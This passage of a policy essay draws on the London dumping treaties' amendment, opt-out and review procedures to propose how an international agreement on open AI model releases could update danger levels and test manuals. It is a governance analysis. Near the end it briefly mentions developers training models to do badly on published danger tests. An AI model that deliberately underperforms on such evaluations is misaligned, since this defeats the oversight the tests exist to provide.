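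A change to the articles, which contain the basic duties, also starts with a two-thirds vote, but it takes effect only after two-thirds of all the parties have formally accepted it, and then only for those that did. A government that does nothing therefore lets an annex change go ahead but delays a change to the articles.

The parties voted to ban radioactive dumping on 12 November 1993, and the ban took effect 100 days later, on 20 February 1994, for every party except Russia. The meeting that removed sewage sludge from the Protocol's permitted list ended on 7 October 2022, according to IMO, and the change also took effect 100 days later, on 15 January 2023.

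Countries can object to a change to give themselves more time to accept it. Canada, China and Finland declared that they couldn't yet accept the change on sludge, but none of them defended sludge dumping when Greenpeace asked about it at the 2024 meeting, according to the London Convention and Protocol record. Finland already banned it in its own waters but was still taking a bill through parliament. China was also working on its domestic procedures, and Canada said it had since accepted the change.

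The 100 days do not include most of the work. The parties commissioned a worldwide review of sludge dumping before they voted, and they had argued about radioactive waste for ten years.

### Iron in the Pacific

In parts of the ocean, plankton grow slowly because the water contains very little iron. Spreading iron there from a ship can set off a bloom that takes up carbon dioxide, and some of the carbon sinks when the plankton die. In 2007 the American company Planktos planned to try this near the Galápagos Islands and sell carbon credits. It was unclear whether the dumping treaties applied, because Planktos wasn't trying to get rid of the iron.

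In 2008 the parties resolved that the treaties do cover ocean fertilization and that governments should allow it only for legitimate scientific research. Their 2010 assessment framework sets out how to decide whether a project qualifies. An authority first checks whether the project would answer a real scientific question, whether other scientists have reviewed it and whether anyone would profit directly from it. If the project passes, the authority assesses the site, the likely effects and the plans for monitoring.

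Governments still disagree about how much force such resolutions have. At the 2024 meeting, Britain called a resolution a binding document, while Japan said resolutions could not create new obligations.

In July 2012 the Haida Salmon Restoration Corporation spread about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate in the Pacific off western Canada. An Indigenous village in the islands of Haida Gwaii had provided about C$2.5 million, hoping to revive its salmon fishery and earn money from carbon credits. Russ George, formerly the head of Planktos, led the project. The public learned of it only in October. Satellites had recorded a large plankton bloom, and pink salmon were unusually plentiful the next year, but salmon numbers vary so much that this is weak evidence that the iron helped.

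The treaty parties issued a statement of concern within weeks of the news. Canadian investigators searched the company's offices in 2013, but no prosecution followed. Nobody could recover the iron, and the resolutions of 2008 and 2010 gave other governments no way to punish anyone.

In October 2013 the Protocol's parties adopted a binding amendment with a new article that forbids governments to allow the geoengineering activities listed in a new Annex 4, unless the list provides for a permit. So far the list has one entry, ocean fertilization, with permits only for research. The article covers only listed techniques, although IMO's *Marine geoengineering* describes the amendment as a ban on every technique that isn't listed. Columbia Law School's *International Governance of mCDR* (2025) also supports the narrower reading. The amendment therefore doesn't apply to a company's unlisted technique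 until the parties add it.

### Twenty-eight more acceptances

The amendment was meant to make later updates easy, but because it adds an article, two-thirds of the parties must accept it before it takes effect. By November 2025, 12 years after its adoption, nine had accepted it. Dixon (2025), in *London Convention and London Protocol Annual Meeting LC47/LP20 meeting 2025*, reports that this total was three more than a year earlier and that 37 of the 55 parties must accept. At three a year, the remaining 28 acceptances would take a little over nine years, until early 2035. At the average rate since 2013, they would take 37 years.

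The number of parties that must accept an amendment also rises as states join the treaty. The Protocol now has 56 parties, so the two-thirds requirement is 38, rounded up. Every three new members add two to that number, so recruiting states can delay amendments.

Few governments seem to oppose the amendment. Denmark had to change its legislation before accepting it, and South Africa wanted to put all four amendments to the Protocol into its law at once. A country where nobody plans to fertilize the sea has little reason to spend parliamentary time on it.

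Companies have meanwhile moved on to other techniques. OSPAR (2026) lists sinking seaweed and adding alkaline minerals, which let seawater absorb more carbon dioxide, among the main approaches under consideration in the Northeast Atlantic. The parties would like to add such techniques to Annex 4, but the fast procedure doesn't work for an annex that isn't in force. At the 2024 meeting, Britain and China wanted to wait for the 2013 amendment to enter into force. The Netherlands saw no problem with amending it immediately. Finland opposed replacing it with a new amendment, because states that had already accepted it would have to revise their approvals. The parties were still debating the issue a year later.

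An outdated list can also forbid too much. German law allowed field research on ocean fertilization but on no other kind of marine geoengineering, so experiments with newer techniques were illegal. In 2023 a German research ship put bales of seaweed into Norwegian waters, apparently with Norway's permission. In late 2024 German officials were still deciding whether this had broken German law, and the government was preparing to add more techniques to the law.

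While they wait, the parties have relied on statements. IMO's *LC 45 LP 18* reports that in 2023 they said geoengineering other than legitimate research should be deferred. A draft resolution for 2024 asked governments to apply this "on a voluntary basis", according to Columbia Law School's *Upcoming Developments in International Governance of Marine Carbon Dioxide Removal* (2024). Britain and the United States thought even that was premature because the definitions weren't ready, and the meeting issued another statement.

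IMO's *Statement on Marine Geoengineering*, from the 2025 meeting, set the work for the following year. The parties would draft a resolution, look for ways to list new techniques and agree on what the rule against financial gain means. That rule matters because the people behind many of the private projects hope to sell carbon credits. IMO's *Meeting Summaries and Schedule* lists the next meeting for 5–9 October 2026. A resolution can guide governments, but it can't reduce the number of acceptances the amendment needs.

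Other groups are writing rules of their own. *New International Coalition Sets Principles For Responsible Iron-Based mCDR Research* (Ranevska, 2026) describes a coalition that aims to set standards for iron experiments. *Marine Carbon Dioxide Removal Policy* (Kleinman Center for Energy Policy, 2026), published in the week set for the treaty meeting, proposes a new authority under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea.

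### Carbon dioxide under the seabed

The parties have used both procedures for carbon dioxide storage. The Protocol originally prohibited companies from pumping captured carbon dioxide from ships into rock under the sea. The parties added carbon dioxide to the permitted list in November 2006, seven months after the Protocol came into force, and the change took effect in February 2007. The gas must go into a geological formation and consist overwhelmingly of carbon dioxide, and nobody may add other waste to it for disposal.

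That left Article 6, which forbids the export of waste for dumping. The rule stops a country from evading the treaty by sending its waste to a neighbour with weaker controls. It also stopped a Belgian factory from sending captured carbon dioxide to a Norwegian storage site, a kind of export nobody had in mind in 1996. In 2009 the parties adopted an amendment that allows such exports if the two governments agree on who is responsible for the permits. By November 2025, 15 parties had accepted it. The amendment needs 22 more acceptances to enter into force, which would take until 2033 at three a year.

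In 2019 the parties got around the delay by agreeing that any of them could deposit a declaration and apply the amendment provisionally before it was in force, as the general law of treaties allows. By November 2025 twelve had done so, and they had ten bilateral agreements, many with Norway. Dixon, who works for the carbon storage research programme IEAGHG, credits the decision with enabling Northern Lights, a Norwegian storage project that is now operating. Landlocked Switzerland has also signed up.

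Provisional application works better for rules that permit an activity than for rules that restrict it. Norway gains customers as soon as one other country joins in, whereas a government that applies a ban early restricts its own industry while competitors carry on. Australia has accepted the geoengineering amendment, but its new permit rules will start only when the amendment is in force. An AI agreement could use provisional application to let some countries share vetted access to a model early, but it would be much less useful for getting them to hold back releases early.

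### A review every 25 years

The parties must review the 1993 ban within 25 years of its taking effect and every 25 years after that. For each review, they must complete a scientific study of the radioactive waste the ban covers, and they may also weigh other factors. The first deadline was 20 February 2019. The ban is still in force, and the next deadline is in 2044.

A review like this ensures that the parties consider new evidence, but the ban continues if they can't agree on what a study means, because lifting it would take another two-thirds vote. The long interval between reviews is reasonable for drums of waste, which change slowly.

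### How fast AI would outrun the rules

AI changes much faster. The evaluator METR reported in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. If the trend holds, the horizon grows over t months by a factor of

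2<sup>t/3.6</sup>

The table applies this to the Protocol's procedure for annexes.

| Time needed | Months | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days after a vote | 3.3 | 1.9 times |
| Six months' notice, then 100 days | 9.3 | 6 times |
| The same, after a proposal just misses the yearly deadline | 21.3 | 60 times |

By late 2025, the geoengineering amendment had been pending for 12 years. The formula gives 40 doublings over that period, but this is not a forecast. METR's tasks are mostly about software, and a time horizon ten times as long doesn't make a model ten times as dangerous. But a test that is hard for the best models when governments adopt it may be too easy a year later to show differences between the best models.

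For a rule on open releases, a more useful comparison is between the procedure and the time open models take to catch up with closed ones. Epoch AI puts that lag at four months on average, or about 122 days. If governments voted on the day a closed model first showed a dangerous ability, an annex change would take effect about three weeks before a comparable open model appeared. By Raschka's count of 93 days for the best open model, the change would be a week late. If governments also had to give six months' notice, it would be late by most estimates. An AI agreement therefore needs a way to call a vote within days instead of waiting for a yearly meeting.

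### Dividing the rules between treaty and annexes

These cases suggest putting lasting duties in the articles and anything that depends on current technology somewhere easier to change.

| Part of the agreement | What it would contain | How governments would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | The definition of release, and the duties to test, to notify other governments and to withhold models above the danger level | Formal acceptance by two-thirds of the parties |
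| Annexes | Danger levels, baseline date and categories of model, such as small biological models | Two-thirds vote, binding after 30 days on parties that don't object |
| Test manual | Questions, tools and methods for altering a model before testing it | Experts update it, and any party can demand a vote |

The annexes should come into force with the treaty. The 2013 amendment's plan for adding techniques was sensible, but it was attached to an article that still isn't in force.

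The articles also need general wording, because a specific prohibition can block something useful that its drafters didn't foresee, as happened with carbon dioxide exports. For example, an article that forbade sending powerful weights abroad would stop a company from giving them to a foreign army, but it would also stop a developer from hosting its model on guarded computers in a country that had made local hosting a condition of joining.

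Thirty days is short for a government that must consult its parliament. Finland needed more than 100 days to accept a ban on something it already prohibited. Governments could deal with this by passing laws in advance that apply annex changes automatically, within limits their parliaments set.

The European Union's AI Act works somewhat like this. The Commission can change the Act's computing threshold for systemic risk, and the change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member governments objects, normally within three months. Unlike the dumping treaties, the Act does not let a single member state opt out.

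Governments should review the danger levels every six months. On METR's trend, the time horizon would roughly triple in that time. They also need to decide what happens if a review ends in deadlock. Even if a hold on releases lapses, the duty to test should continue, since testing costs developers relatively little and produces the evidence for the next vote.

### If China or the United States opts out

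The opt-out is the main weakness of this design, because a limit on open models needs both China and the United States.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a stricter procedure. If its parties can't reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough to tighten the limits on chemicals it already controls. The decision binds every party, usually after six months. Under the original text, the majority also had to account for at least half of the parties' consumption of those chemicals, so many small users could not outvote a few large ones. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment, which each state chooses whether to accept.

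An AI agreement could borrow the idea of weighting votes. A new danger level might take effect only if the governments accepting it had authority over the developers of at least 90% of models near that level. China and the United States would then each have a veto, but a limit that either of them rejected would do little good anyway. The 90% rule would also spare the other parties from restricting their own developers when doing so would achieve little.

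The alternative is to bind both countries by majority vote, but then they might not join. Finke expects governments to change their assessment of AI faster than in other fields, and so to want a plausible way out. Finke adds that a state with too little freedom under an agreement is more likely to break it. Opting out of one annex change is milder than leaving the treaty, because the state still has to test its models and share the results. Russia likewise stayed in the Convention after refusing the ban, and eventually accepted the ban.

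Smaller states could keep an ordinary opt-out with a time limit. A government that objected would say which evidence it disputed, and its objection would expire after six months unless renewed. That would have suited Finland, which only needed time for its parliament to act. A government could still renew its objection indefinitely to attract developers of dangerous models, so the other parties should be able to deny that government's developers help with hosting and the agreement's other benefits.

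### Keeping control of the experts

Moving the details into annexes and manuals gives more power to the people who write those documents. The invented model Heron showed a gain of 12 points over the fixed baseline, which is between the danger levels of 5 and 20 and so calls for a closer look. If the experts replaced the questions with harder ones and the gain fell to 4 points, Heron would no longer need that closer look, even though no government had voted to relax the rules. More sensitive questions could equally raise the gain above 20.

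The parties to the dumping treaties became more careful over time about delegating technical definitions. In 1972 they let the IAEA alone define which high-level waste was unfit for dumping. In 1993 they also needed a threshold of radioactivity below which the ban would not apply, since almost all mud and sludge is slightly radioactive. The IAEA defines that threshold too, but the parties have to adopt it.

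An AI agreement could let experts revise the manual as long as the revision didn't cause any model already tested to cross a danger level. Governments would have to vote on any revision that did, as they would on a change to an annex. Experts might also need the power to act before a vote, for instance by holding back one model for 60 days when a test gives an alarming result. The hold would then end unless governments confirmed it.

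Interested groups will try to influence whoever has these powers. Before the 2024 dumping meeting, Ocean Visions, a network that supports research on ocean carbon removal, published a statement against the draft resolution. The first version appeared to be backed by more than 400 scientists, but several of those named said they had never signed it. At the same meeting, the parties admitted Friends of the Earth International and OceanCare as observers. For the time being, they turned down SilverLining, which promotes research on climate interventions, and the Negative Emission Platform, which represents carbon removal companies. The parties may have had good reasons, but a body that hears mostly from one side will find it harder to persuade the other side.

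Companies with open models and those with closed ones would both lobby an expert panel on AI releases. The panel should hear from both, and from countries that depend on open models. Its members should disclose who pays them. Outsiders also need to be able to check the panel's work. Publishing the test questions immediately would let developers train their models to do badly on them, so the panel could publish each set after it stops using those questions.
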